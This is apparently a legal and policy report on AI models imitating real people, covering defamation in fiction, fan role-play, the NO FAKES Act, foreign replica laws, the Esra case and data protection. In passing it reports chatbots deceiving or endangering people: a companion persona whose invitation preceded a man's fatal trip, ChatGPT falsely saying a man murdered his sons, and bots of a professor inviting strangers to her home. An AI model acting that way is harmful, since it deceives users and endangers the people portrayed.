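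Judge Files dissented, pointing out that the three witnesses besides Bindrim who recognised him in the book had all taken part in or observed his marathons. Files also pointed out that the argument used Herford's similarities to Bindrim to identify him, then treated the differences as libel. On that logic, almost any character loosely based on someone could defame them. The National Law Journal called the case devastating for fiction writers if it meant what it seemed to mean, though it acknowledged the unusual facts. Doubleday later sued Mitchell.

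Later decisions have been more favorable to authors. Bertha Aguilar sued over a character called Bertha in the film *Zoot Suit*, saying the character portrayed her as a woman of loose morals. In *Aguilar v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1985), the California Court of Appeal applied the test from *Bindrim* and ruled for the studio. *De Havilland* (2018) also undercuts the reasoning on fault in *Bindrim*. The *Bindrim* court inferred actual malice largely because Mitchell knew what had really happened and wrote something else. The *De Havilland* court held that writing fiction cannot by itself prove actual malice, because all fiction is knowingly untrue. A public figure now has to show, much as Files had argued, that the author meant readers to take a damaging invention as fact or recklessly ignored the risk that they would.

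De Havilland's other claim was for false light, a privacy claim against someone who publicly gives a false impression of someone else that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It overlaps heavily with defamation, and as in defamation, a public figure must prove actual malice. She objected to an invented interview, a joke about Frank Sinatra's drinking, and lines in which her character said "bitch", once about her sister. The real de Havilland had called her sister a "Dragon Lady". The court found the portrayal flattering overall and the insults close enough to the truth. It also doubted that viewers take every line of a docudrama literally.

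The pop group romance is therefore low-risk as long as its inventions are harmless, such as falling in love on a tour bus. A realistic story in which a named singer beats his girlfriend is far riskier, especially if there are already rumours about him.

Defamation is harder to prove when the story is fantasy. *Defamation in Fiction*, a law review article, opens with a 1979 *Penthouse* story about the sexual exploits of a baton-twirling Miss America contestant. Kimberli Pring, a real contestant, sued and won before a Wyoming jury. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1982 because the woman in the story made men levitate, which no reader could have taken as fact.

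### What a disclaimer achieves

A note such as "none of this happened" supports the argument that nobody took a story's dialogue as genuine, and on AO3 it keeps the story outside the impersonation rule. But a court will also look at the rest of the context. The defendants in *Bindrim* argued that the word "novel" protected them, and the court disagreed.

The familiar disclaimer that any resemblance to real people is coincidental is counterproductive in RPF, where the resemblance is deliberate. Labelling a story honestly may protect its author better than thinly disguising its subject. Readers of *Touching* who recognised Bindrim had to guess which parts were true, whereas readers of a story tagged as RPF know from the start that the author made up the events. However, real names remove any doubt about whom the story concerns.

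A disclaimer that a story is fiction does not make private information in it, such as a singer's real home address or illness, any less true or dangerous.

### Stories and companions

The same fan might instead ask the model to play one of the singers in a conversation. Both requests attribute invented words to a real person by name, but they differ in several ways.

| | Romance on an archive | Companion that plays the singer |
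|---|---|---|
| Who writes the next line? | The author, who can revise it before posting | The model, in answer to the user's last message |
| Is there an ending? | Usually | Only when the user stops |
| Does the character address the user? | Rarely, and in the same words for every reader | Yes, using what the user has revealed |
| Is it public? | Yes, with tags, comments and moderators | Usually not |

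Some people conclude that interaction turns fiction into simulation, so the freedom to write stories doesn't extend to chat. The law gives them some support. The court in *De Havilland* listed video games with T-shirts and greeting cards when it described cases about merchandise. Tushnet (2018), in *Feud lawsuit foiled, but questions about transformativeness remain*, questioned the court's broad statements on free expression, since sketch artists and game designers had both lost publicity cases. But EA lost the football cases because its games copied the players faithfully, not because they were interactive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection and pointed out that children had long read adventure books in which they chose the plot.

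Two friends who write alternate paragraphs of a pop group romance are writing fiction, and so is a fan who does the same with a model. The fan still decides what the characters want and can throw away a bad scene. The fan's role changes when they stop directing the singer and become the person the singer is talking to. They then respond to the character as a partner, and may tell it about a bad day at work in the hope of sympathy. Companion role-play also has no ending, so it can become a daily habit in a way that a finished story rarely does.

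A private chat is unlikely to harm the singer's reputation, since its only reader knows that the model invented the words. But it also lacks the oversight of a fan fiction archive, where commenters can tell a writer that a story has gone too far and moderators can act if someone posts a singer's address. If a fan chatting alone with an AI companion starts planning to act on a fantasy, only the model can detect it.

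### Attachment and stalking

The most serious version of this worry concerns the singer's safety. Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA told Reuters that stalkers were a risk because users might form romantic attachments to an AI companion that claims to be a star.

Crabtree-Ireland's fear is reasonable, given that his members have stalkers, but it is a prediction. He did not cite a stalker who had started with a chatbot, or a study showing that such bots make stalking more common. He was also describing bots that claim to be the real person, and models should refuse to make that claim anyway. Bue's fatal trip to meet "Big sis Billie" shows that a chatbot's invitation can get someone to travel, though he seems to have believed she was real.

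People became obsessed with celebrities long before chatbots existed, and a fan can build an elaborate fantasy about a singer from songs and photographs. Unlike a poster or a story, a companion chatbot can reply affectionately every night, which could plausibly strengthen the fan's belief that the real singer would feel the same. It could also satisfy some fans who would otherwise have written to her. Only research that followed fans over time could show which effect is larger. Until then, the risk justifies some caution about romantic companions, but it is too speculative to justify refusing every conversation with a celebrity character.

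### Request 2, and the chat version

A model should write the romance. Readers will know the story is fiction, and the fan plans to post it in an archive meant for such stories. Refusing would do little to protect the group, since the archive already holds many similar stories that people wrote without AI.

Pop groups often include teenagers, and a model should not write romance about real people under eighteen, although AO3 accepts stories about them. The model should also leave out private facts and avoid plausible accusations, such as that a named member has a drug habit or was violent towards a real former partner. If the plot needs a villain, the model can invent a manager. Explicit scenes raise a separate question about consent, even if the story is lawful. If the fan wants help sending the story to the singer, the model should advise against it, as most RPF writers would.

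Suppose the fan asks to chat with the singer instead. A short, openly fictional conversation about how she writes songs is harmless, and so is a scene in which the fan plays an invented character, such as a new drummer. The model should decline to play the singer as the fan's girlfriend in an open-ended chat with no story. That would offer the fan a relationship under a real woman's name, and if a company sold it, her name would help sell the product, much as Valentino's would on the imaginary cookbook. There is little evidence of danger, but the fan loses little if the model refuses, because it can still write the love story or play a singer who doesn't exist.

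During permitted role-play, the model should watch for signs that the fan has stopped treating it as fiction. If the fan asks which hotel the band is using next week, for example, the model should step out of character and decline to help find the musician.

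## Digital replica laws and what they leave out

Much of the law on imitating real people predates voice cloning, so judges have had to adapt rules about photographs, soundalike singers and football video games. More recently, legislators have written statutes about digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The most ambitious American proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which would give every person a federal right over replicas of themselves, but Congress has not passed it. The bill's definition of a replica still matters because California already uses almost the same wording, and most of the seven test requests fall outside it.

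### What the NO FAKES Act would protect

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591) defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness. The replica must appear in a sound recording, an image, an audiovisual work or a transmission. The definition covers works in which the person never performed or appeared, and versions that materially alter the fundamental character of a real performance or appearance. It excludes sampling, remixing and remastering done with the copyright holder's permission.

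The NRSC's video of Chuck Schumer would meet this definition because he did not appear in the footage, even though he had really said the line. A cartoon of Schumer saying it would fall outside the definition because a cartoon is not highly realistic.

The bill would give each person the right to authorise the use of digital replicas of themselves. Unlike most right of publicity claims, a claim under it would not require commercial use. A teenager who posted a convincing fake of a classmate as a joke could be liable.

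A living person could not sell the right outright, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. This partly answers the objection that autonomy is an awkward basis for a right people can sell. The person could still license it for up to ten years at a time, through a signed agreement that described the intended uses reasonably specifically. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval, could last five years at most and would end on their eighteenth birthday. Union agreements that deal with replicas would be exempt from these limits. After death the right would last ten years, and heirs could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years in total, for as long as they kept the voice or likeness in authorised public use.

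EFF, which opposes the bill, thinks these limits protect performers too little, according to Complete Music Update (2026). It worries that performers will license their likeness to a studio or record label and lose control of it. One clause supports this concern by letting a replica made under a licence stay in use, on the licence's terms, after the licence ends. This makes sense for a finished film, which a studio could not release if an actor might withdraw her face from it ten years later. But if a young singer signs a broadly worded licence, replicas of her might stay in use for decades.

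### Publishing a replica and selling the tool

The bill would create liability for two activities. One is making an unauthorised replica available to the public, for example by posting or broadcasting it. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, says the bill also covers people who "produce" a replica, but the bill's list of prohibited activities does not include production alone. The committee's version also removed the word "produced" from the exclusions for news and satire, which suggests the drafters had publication in mind. If the employee in request 6 rehearsed the pay talk at home with a clone of the boss's voice, the bill would probably not apply.

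A person who publishes a replica is liable only if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. Someone who reposts a fake believing it is real can escape liability by taking it down promptly after learning the truth. A platform that hosts other people's uploads generally becomes liable only after it receives a proper notice or a court order.

The other activity is supplying a product or service that makes unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". The supplier is liable if the product meets any one of these conditions:

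- Its designers made it primarily for that purpose.
- It has only limited commercial use apart from that purpose.
- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for that purpose.

Under a safe harbour, merely supplying other tools does not make the supplier liable for replicas that reach the public. This would protect the developer of a general video model that can depict anyone, but not the supplier of an app advertised as a way to hear a named singer say whatever the user types. The bill would therefore not force developers of general models to refuse requests for replicas, though it would give them a strong reason not to advertise with the names of people who have not agreed.

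The phrase "specifically identified" may leave a gap. Lovo sold Paul Lehrman's cloned voice under the name "Kyle Snow", as one of many voices in a general text-to-speech product. Lovo could argue that the product was not designed to copy anyone it had identified. Judge Oetken rejected a similar argument about made-up names under New York law, but the statute he was interpreting did not contain this phrase. Lovo could still be liable for publishing clips of the cloned voice, as it did when it promoted the software.

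A company can also have more than one role. X could rely on the safe harbour for tools when a user generates a replica with Grok, but it would have a platform's duties once the user posted the result.

### Exclusions, labels and damages

The bill excludes several uses of replicas:

- **News.** A real news, public affairs or sports report can use a replica that is its subject or is materially relevant to it.
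- **Biography and history.** A documentary or biographical work can portray someone as themselves, with some fictionalisation, unless it creates the false impression that the person took part. A further limit applies to replicas in music set to film.
- **Comment and humour.** The use must be "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody".
- **Brief use.** The replica's appearance is fleeting or negligible.
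- **Advertising for any of these.** The replica must be relevant to the work advertised.

None of these exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas. The 2026 bill separately protects nonprofit libraries and archives, along with accredited nonprofit schools and universities acting without a commercial purpose. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* identifies this protection as new.

The exclusion covers satire as well as parody, so a replica of a famous singer ranting about airline fees could qualify even though the joke is about airlines. But "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" are vague, and a judge who disliked a joke could use either phrase against it. In *Falwell*, the Supreme Court rejected a First Amendment exception for "outrageous" material because it would have invited the same kind of subjective judgment.

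The NRSC's ad with a fake James Talarico is a difficult case for these exclusions. Reading out his old posts is commentary on a candidate, but judges could disagree about whether the added admiring remarks are satirical exaggeration or misrepresent what he thinks. The "AI GENERATED" label would not help the NRSC, because the bill rules out any defence based on a notice that a replica is unauthorised or made with AI.

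Under that rule, a defendant could not win just by pointing to the label, but the label might still be evidence that a video was satire, or that a biographical film did not pretend to contain real footage. The rule makes most sense for imitations that compete with the person imitated, since a singer whose cloned voice appears on someone else's album loses listeners whether or not the cover mentions AI. It makes less sense for replicas that do harm only when people think they are real.

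| Defendant | Minimum award for publishing a replica | Minimum award for supplying a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that did not try | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

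A claimant who proves larger losses receives those instead, plus the defendant's profits from the use. Courts could add punitive damages if the defendant acted wilfully and with malice, fraud or knowledge that the conduct was illegal. A defendant who loses also pays the claimant's legal fees. A defendant who wins recovers their own fees only if the suit was not brought in good faith, so a satirist could win and still face a large legal bill.

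### The dispute over takedowns

Most disputes over replicas would never reach a judge, because the bill lets people ask platforms to remove them. The process has four steps:

1. The person portrayed, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the replica. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that none of the exclusions for news, satire and similar uses applies.
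2. The platform removes the material as soon as it feasibly can. Sites that mainly host users' uploads must also remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one specific file or recording.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notice. It requires a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury, contact details and consent to a lawsuit in federal court.
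4. The platform can restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the claimant has sued.

Donaldson writes that the platform restores the content if nobody sues, but the bill lets the platform decide whether to restore it. A platform keeps its own protection even if it never restores anything.

EFF's main objection is that this process will remove lawful speech. Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make such work easier to suppress, and reports that EFF signed a letter asking senators not to advance it in its current form. EFF's earlier post *Tell Congress* (2026) calls the bill another layer of censorship on top of existing takedown systems.

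The bill's incentives support the objection. Suppose a governor's office complains about a satirical video. The platform owes at least $25,000 if it leaves the video up and a court later decides that it was not satire, but owes nothing for removing it, even if it was plainly lawful. A large platform that receives thousands of notices therefore has little reason to check whether each video is satire. To get the video restored, the satirist has to find a notary and give the governor's office a home address or similar contact details, and the platform may still decline.

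One clause meant to help platforms limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believed the material was not a digital replica. This does little for satire. When a satirical video is plainly a replica, the platform's doubt is about whether the satire exclusion applies, and the clause doesn't address mistakes about that.

Anonymous critics also risk being identified. A claimant can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, and no judge has to consider first whether the video was lawful.

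EFF is less convincing about the bill's scope. Its June post describes "a broad property right in someone's look, voice, and general style", but the bill's definition doesn't mention style. It requires a highly realistic voice or visual likeness that is readily identifiable as the person's, so the bill would not make a comedian liable for borrowing another's timing.

Supporters say the bill targets fraud and exploitation. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, said that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass". She has also denied that the bill threatens free speech. The RIAA, the recording industry's trade body, emphasizes the bill's wide support in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), and S&P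 Global (2026) counts major technology firms among the backers. The firms' support is some evidence that platforms can manage the takedown duties, but it is little evidence of how the bill would affect uploaders, who are the ones harmed by a wrongful removal.

The best reply to EFF is the penalty for false notices. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that a replica is unauthorised, or that no exclusion applies, owes at least $25,000 per notice. Failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. The governor's office would therefore risk this penalty if it complained about obvious satire without considering the exclusion. But the satirist would have to sue to collect and prove what the office had or had not considered, and most people will not go to court over the loss of a joke video.

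The critics are right about takedowns, but the problem seems fixable. Congress could require platforms to restore material when the claimant does not sue, and could extend the protection for reasonable mistakes to cover mistakes about whether an exclusion applies. Neither change would help scammers, who are unlikely to swear before a notary that a fake investment advertisement is satire.

### Where the bill stands

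Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced S. 4591 in May 2026, and two House members introduced a companion bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version by unanimous voice vote on June 18, despite some disagreement. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* notes that three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns, while the Democrat Alex Padilla drew attention to the duties on platforms. Cruz asked whether the bill did enough to protect parody made with AI.

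Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the administration was offering to support the bill, along with children's online safety measures, if Congress would block state AI laws. The negotiations did not produce a deal.

On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he questioned whether AI images like those Donald Trump shares, or satire from sites like *The Onion*, could violate it. Coons replied that the bill had been through hearings and committee votes and was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

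Cruz's concern about *The Onion* is weaker than it sounds. The site's written articles would not be replicas, and a fake video from a well-known humour site would be among the clearest cases of satire. Trump's images are harder to classify because some are jokes, some are attacks and some could pass for photographs.

Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill since. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

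### State and foreign laws

Even if Congress passed the bill, replica law would still vary by state. The bill would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, but it would preserve claims that existed on January 2, 2025, and state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Donaldson notes that Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, would survive. Older publicity claims that cover replicas would also survive. California's two main replica laws took effect on January 1, 2025, one day before the cutoff.

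The bill would also avoid the appeals courts' disagreement over Section 230. Its text classifies it as an intellectual property law, so platforms could not use Section 230 as a defense against a replica claim anywhere in the country.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it does | Does it cover a text persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Anyone | Bars unauthorised publication of a person's voice or likeness, and tools made mainly to produce them | Only through its protection of names in advertising and sales |
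| California, AB 2602 | Performers and other workers | Voids vague contract terms that let a replica replace their work, if they had no lawyer or union | No |
| California, AB 1836 | Dead personalities | Requires consent for replicas in films, shows and recordings, with exceptions such as satire | No |
| New York, Civil Rights Law 50-f | Dead performers | Restricts the use of their replicas without consent | No |
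| New York, General Obligations Law 5-302 | Performers and other workers | Voids replica terms much as AB 2602 does | No |
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | The audience | Requires disclosure of deepfakes | Not as a deepfake, but users must know they are talking to an AI |
| Denmark, 2025 proposal | Anyone | Would require consent to share realistic imitations of a person | No |

The ELVIS Act is broader than the federal bill in one way. It defines a voice as a sound readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person, including a simulation of that person's voice, and does not require the imitation to be highly realistic or made by a computer. It might therefore cover a human soundalike.

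The two contract laws address a narrower problem, the one Preminger and Kugler describe for film extras. They don't help people who never signed a contract, and the people a model imitates usually haven't signed one. New York's other replica law covers only the dead, but living people there can rely on the older statute under which Lehrman's and Sage's claims went ahead.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending its copyright law to protect people against realistic imitations. The protection would cover everyone, famous or not, and last until 50 years after death, with an exception for satire and parody. The government planned for the change to take effect on March 31, 2026, but it is unclear whether it has become law. Like the NO FAKES Act, the proposal would require permission to copy a person's face or voice, even when nothing is being sold.

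The EU's AI Act protects viewers by requiring anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. It does not require the consent of the person portrayed. The duty to disclose has applied since August 2, 2026. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, and for evidently satirical or fictional works the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. That is a more sensible rule for comedy than the oversized disclaimers California tried to impose. But the Act does little for a singer whose cloned voice appears on an album she never recorded, because a truthful label satisfies the law.

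In November 2026, British actors called for personality rights, which would give them control over the use of their voice and appearance. English law has no general right of publicity. An actor who objects to an AI copy usually has to argue passing off, a claim that depends on misleading customers. The singer Rihanna won such a case against Topshop over a T-shirt that carried her photograph, but only because buyers were likely to think she had approved it. A clear notice that an AI copy is unauthorised would weaken such a claim, so the actors are asking for protection that existing law does not offer. If Parliament limited the new right to voice and appearance, it would resemble the American bill, but novelists and comedians would have good reason to oppose a right that also covered names or mannerisms.

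### Why text personas fall outside

A text persona appears to fall outside the NO FAKES Act because it imitates neither a voice nor a face. But some of the bill's wording is loose, and a lawyer for someone like the psychologist in request 4 could try several arguments that it does cover text personas.

The bill's definition of a digital replica fits sound and pictures better than text. It pairs "voice" with "visual likeness", requires a highly realistic representation, and depends on whether the person actually performed or appeared. A psychologist would not normally be said to "perform" in a paragraph of written advice. The bill does not define "voice", however, and the word can also refer to a writer's style.

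"Transmission" is also undefined. The word most naturally covers live material that nobody records, such as a phone call in a cloned voice. Every chatbot reply travels over a network, but a transmission counts only if it carries a recognisable voice or likeness.

Posting a screenshot of a chat does not publish a replica, because the image shows words rather than the person. A realistic AI-generated portrait beside the persona's name could be a replica, but the replies still would not be. The owner could remove the portrait and keep the bot running.

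The rules on products do not help the lawyer either, since they apply only to tools that make digital replicas. The bill also does not protect names, so it would not help Julia Angwin's complaint against Grammarly, which rests on her name and invented advice.

The reading therefore holds, so small changes to a product can have large legal effects. The singer chatbot in request 3 is outside the bill if it produces only text. If its builder adds a voice mode that sounds like the singer, it becomes a service for making replicas of one person, and the builder is liable even if a notice on every screen says that she is not involved. If the voice mode uses a generic synthetic voice instead, the chatbot is still outside the bill. The same applies to the actor in request 7, except that a replica generated for one user in private may never reach the public.

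Of the seven requests as worded, only the senator's video clearly involves a digital replica. A developer cannot use these laws to justify refusing all text role-play of real people.

Leaving text out of these laws seems right on the whole. A law that required consent for written imitation would cover the press conference spoof, the pop group romance and a great many novels. People have also learned that a typed quotation doesn't prove someone said it, whereas many still trust a recording. Herbold and colleagues' experiment with imitated politicians is a reason for caution, but it concerns how plausible the words were, not whether a transcript is good evidence.

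Because digital replica laws leave out text, other laws have to address some of the harm. A text bot that tells lonely fans it is the singer can do serious damage without her voice or face, as Bue's death after his chats with "Big sis Billie" suggests. In the United States, she would have to rely on false endorsement, publicity or online impersonation claims, all of which have gaps. The EU addresses the deception more directly, since Article 50 also requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, including in text, unless that is obvious. This is a better model for regulating text personas than a wider definition of replicas, because it targets deception and leaves openly fictional role-play alone.

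### Request 5: the senator's confession

The user in request 5 wants a realistic video of a senator confessing to a crime, labelled as parody. The model should decline that version and offer one that nobody could mistake for real footage.

Under the NO FAKES Act the video would be a digital replica, and posting it would create liability unless an exclusion applied. The label would not be a defence. The user would have to show that the video was bona fide satire, which depends on what the senator says in it. A confession to stealing the Washington Monument and hiding it in a garage is plainly a joke even without the label, but a solemn confession to taking a bribe contains no joke apart from the label.

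The bill is not law, but *Falwell* and defamation law support the same conclusion. A user who invents a bribe knows the accusation is false, which is enough for actual malice. The remaining issue is whether viewers would believe it. If a stranger cropped out the label, someone who then saw the bribery video would have no reason to doubt it.

The user has a serious argument that a model that declines to produce the confession may be refusing protected speech, since Judge Mendez treated Christopher Kohls's video of Kamala Harris as political speech even though it used a realistic cloned voice. But almost every line of Kohls's script made clear that it was a joke, and a believable confession would give its audience no such signal.

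An absurd crime may not be enough to prevent deception if the senator's face and voice are perfect. Someone could cut the confession down to the four seconds in which she looks into the camera and says, "I did it, and I'm sorry." The model can reduce this risk by making every line absurd or by changing the medium. A puppet, a cartoon or an obvious caricature makes the same point about the senator, is much harder to pass off as evidence, and probably falls outside the bill's definition because it is not highly realistic. The model can also write the confession as a comic script.

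The model should decline to make realistic satire about a plausible crime, because some viewers will think they have watched a senator confess. It should decline even when satirists object, as some will and sometimes rightly, that the realism is the joke. As with the press conference spoof, the model can still help caricature a real conviction or a documented scandal.

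## Private individuals and sexual role-play

The senator in request 5 can object that viewers will believe a false confession. If an employee passes round a chatbot that imitates his boss, the boss cannot make the same objection, because his colleagues know he never said those things, but he may still feel wronged. Lawyers call this kind of wrong a dignitary harm, which means treating a person in a way that disregards their standing or their control over intimate matters, even when nobody is deceived and nothing is sold. The idea is vaguer than fraud or lost income, but German courts can ban a novel because of it, so judges there have had to define it more precisely.

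### The *Esra* decision

Section 823 of the German Civil Code lets people sue over injuries to life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right. According to the case report *BVerfGE 34 269 1973 Princess Soraya*, German courts had little sympathy for civil suits over defamation or privacy until after the Second World War. Plaintiffs argued that reputation and privacy formed a "personality right" covered by Section 823, and the courts eventually agreed. In the Soraya case, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages against a publisher that had printed an invented interview with the former wife of the Shah of Iran.

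Maxim Biller's novel *Esra* (2003) is about a love affair in Munich between Adam, a writer and the narrator, and Esra, an actress. Biller had been in a relationship for a year and a half with an actress whose daughter fell seriously ill during that time. Esra also has a gravely ill daughter, and Adam describes having sex with Esra. Esra's mother, Lale, owns a hotel on the Turkish coast and comes across as a mentally ill alcoholic who bullies her family. The real actress's mother also owned a hotel in Turkey.

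Both women sued. The first version of the book even gave Lale the Right Livelihood Award, which the real mother had won. The publisher replaced the women's prizes with invented ones, but the courts found that people could still recognise them and banned the book. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 13 June 2007* sets out how to weigh such a claim against artistic freedom:

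1. Readers who know the person's circumstances must be able to recognise them without detective work. The person does not have to be famous, since recognition by acquaintances can hurt the most.
2. A court must begin by presuming that a novel is fiction. Nobody has a right not to inspire a character. A disclaimer that any resemblance is coincidental does not settle the matter, because the court has to judge the text itself.
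3. The court then applies a sliding scale. The closer the character is to the real person, the more serious the intrusion, and the more intimate the subject, the more the author must fictionalise it.

The mother's claim failed at the third step, at least on the lower courts' reasoning, because Biller told much of Lale's story through rumours and other people's accounts, so readers had no particular reason to take it as fact. The court sent the mother's case back for another decision. The actress won because Adam recounts the affair as his own experience, in realistic detail, and the court held that she did not have to put up with readers wondering whether the sex scenes had happened. The portrayal of her daughter's illness would have justified the ban by itself. Biller could still publish a version that removed those passages or made the actress harder to identify.

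The vote was five to three. Justices Hohmann-Dennhardt and Gaier argued in dissent that readers who recognise a person in a novel still don't know which events are true. They thought the majority's rule would force authors to avoid sex scenes with any recognisable character, and doubted that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* could be published under it. They also found it inconsistent to treat the same novel as fiction about the mother but fact about the daughter. Justice Hoffmann-Riem accepted that publishing a realistic account of a partner's most intimate sexual behaviour violates that partner's rights, but he was not convinced that Biller had done so. He saw no reason to drop the presumption of fiction for the sex scenes while keeping it for the claim that a woman was an alcoholic who neglected her children.

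The dissenters have the better argument about banning a whole novel, since a ban is a drastic remedy. Their argument is a weaker defence of a chatbot that plays someone's former girlfriend, because it relies on literary scholars' view that Biller had turned his material into something new. *Esra* also concerned a published book, so it offers little guidance on a chat that only one person reads. The person portrayed does not always win, either. Soon after *Esra*, the same court found no violation in two other cases, one of them about a play based on the killing of a 14-year-old girl (Lamprecht-Weißenborn, 2008, *Artistic Freedom versus Personality Rights*).

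American law would have handled the actress's complaint differently. The right of publicity mainly protects the commercial value of an identity, and under *De Havilland* she would have had no veto over her portrayal in a book. She could have sued for defamation or false light if the sex scenes were false, or for public disclosure of private facts if they were true. Either way, she would have had to tell a court which scenes had happened. The German court thought it unreasonable to ask that of her, and an approach based on dignity has the advantage of not requiring it.

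The disadvantage is unpredictability. Hoffmann-Riem complained that authors could not tell from the decision how much they had to fictionalise. A developer that only told a model to "respect people's dignity" would create the same problem, so the developer's rules need to name particular situations.

### Bots of private individuals

The public has a strong interest in discussing how a senator votes and a much weaker one in discussing how a dentist behaves at home. Defamation law and *Falwell* reflect this difference. A private individual also has fewer ways to reply. If a bot invents an opinion for a famous singer, she can correct it in front of millions of followers, whereas a dentist in the same position may never learn which patients saw the invented opinion.

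Jennifer Crecente was 18 when her former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In 2024 her father, Drew, learned from a Google Alert for her name that a Character.AI user had made a chatbot of her. According to Futurism's *An AI Company Published a Chatbot Based on a Murdered Woman*, the bot's profile called her a "knowledgeable and friendly AI character" and offered advice on journalism and video games. Those subjects fit her uncle Brian better, a former editor of the gaming site Kotaku, so the profile may have confused the two. Nearly 70 people had chatted with the bot. After Brian complained on X, Character.AI deleted it and said it broke the company's rules.

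Because Jennifer Crecente was dead, her case is a poor guide to what a living person could claim in court. But a user could make a bot of a living neighbour in the same way, and the neighbour would find it only by luck. Brian Crecente asked why grieving people should have to report such a bot and hope that the company does the right thing. Character.AI had a rule against the bot but evidently did not apply it until the family complained.

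In a Massachusetts case that became public in early 2025, prosecutors accused James Florence of stalking a university professor for years and setting up sexual chatbots that answered as her. He had given the bots her home address, and they invited strangers to visit. He agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking.

### Data protection and invented statements

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may give private individuals a remedy that doesn't depend on fame or lost income. It applies to any information relating to an identifiable person, true or false, so an invented statement about a named person may be personal data. Organisations that process personal data must keep it accurate, and people can ask them to correct it or, in some circumstances, erase it.

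In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under the accuracy rule on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, along with correct details about his family and home town.

Open fiction is a harder case, because accuracy under the GDPR depends on what the data is for. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that a trainee accountant's exam answers were his personal data, but that he could not use the right of correction to replace the wrong ones, since they were meant to record what he knew on the day. By similar reasoning, a line that a model invents for a boss in a rehearsal is probably not inaccurate unless someone uses it as a record of what the boss said, for example by putting it in the boss's personnel file.

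The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities and requires EU countries to make allowances for artistic and literary expression. The household exemption is narrow. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply the equivalent exemption in an earlier law to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a web page and mentioned that one had injured her foot. Rehearsing a pay negotiation may be too closely connected with work to qualify, and the exemption would not cover the company running the model. Data protection law is therefore most useful against bots that present inventions as fact or publish someone's private details, and it gives developers little reason to refuse an openly fictional rehearsal.

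### Request 6: the pay talk

A model should help an employee rehearse a conversation about pay with their boss. The rehearsal deceives nobody, and the boss loses nothing if the employee is better prepared. Before a difficult meeting, many people would tell a friend the same details the employee types in, such as the boss's temper and likely objections. The model should mention that its version of the boss is a guess, because an employee who trusts it too much may prepare for the wrong conversation. If the employee wants the pretend boss to confess to an affair, which has nothing to do with pay, the model should return to the subject.

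If the employee wants to share a bot of the boss with colleagues, the model should decline to play him without his agreement. Everyone who uses the bot will recognise him. Sooner or later somebody will get it to say something humiliating, or something believable about redundancies, and the boss will not be there to answer. An invented manager who insists that the budget is fixed would give the colleagues nearly as much practice. The model can still write a short, affectionate sketch for the boss's leaving party, since the author can cut anything cruel before the boss hears it.

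### The Take It Down Act

Most law on sexual portrayals concerns pictures. The main federal statute in the United States is the Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It criminalises knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). A synthetic image counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. Because the offence is publishing the image, a user who generates one and never shows it to anyone does not commit the offence.

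Platforms' duties began a year later. The FTC (2026) says websites and apps that host users' content must give people a way to request removal of an image, and must take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

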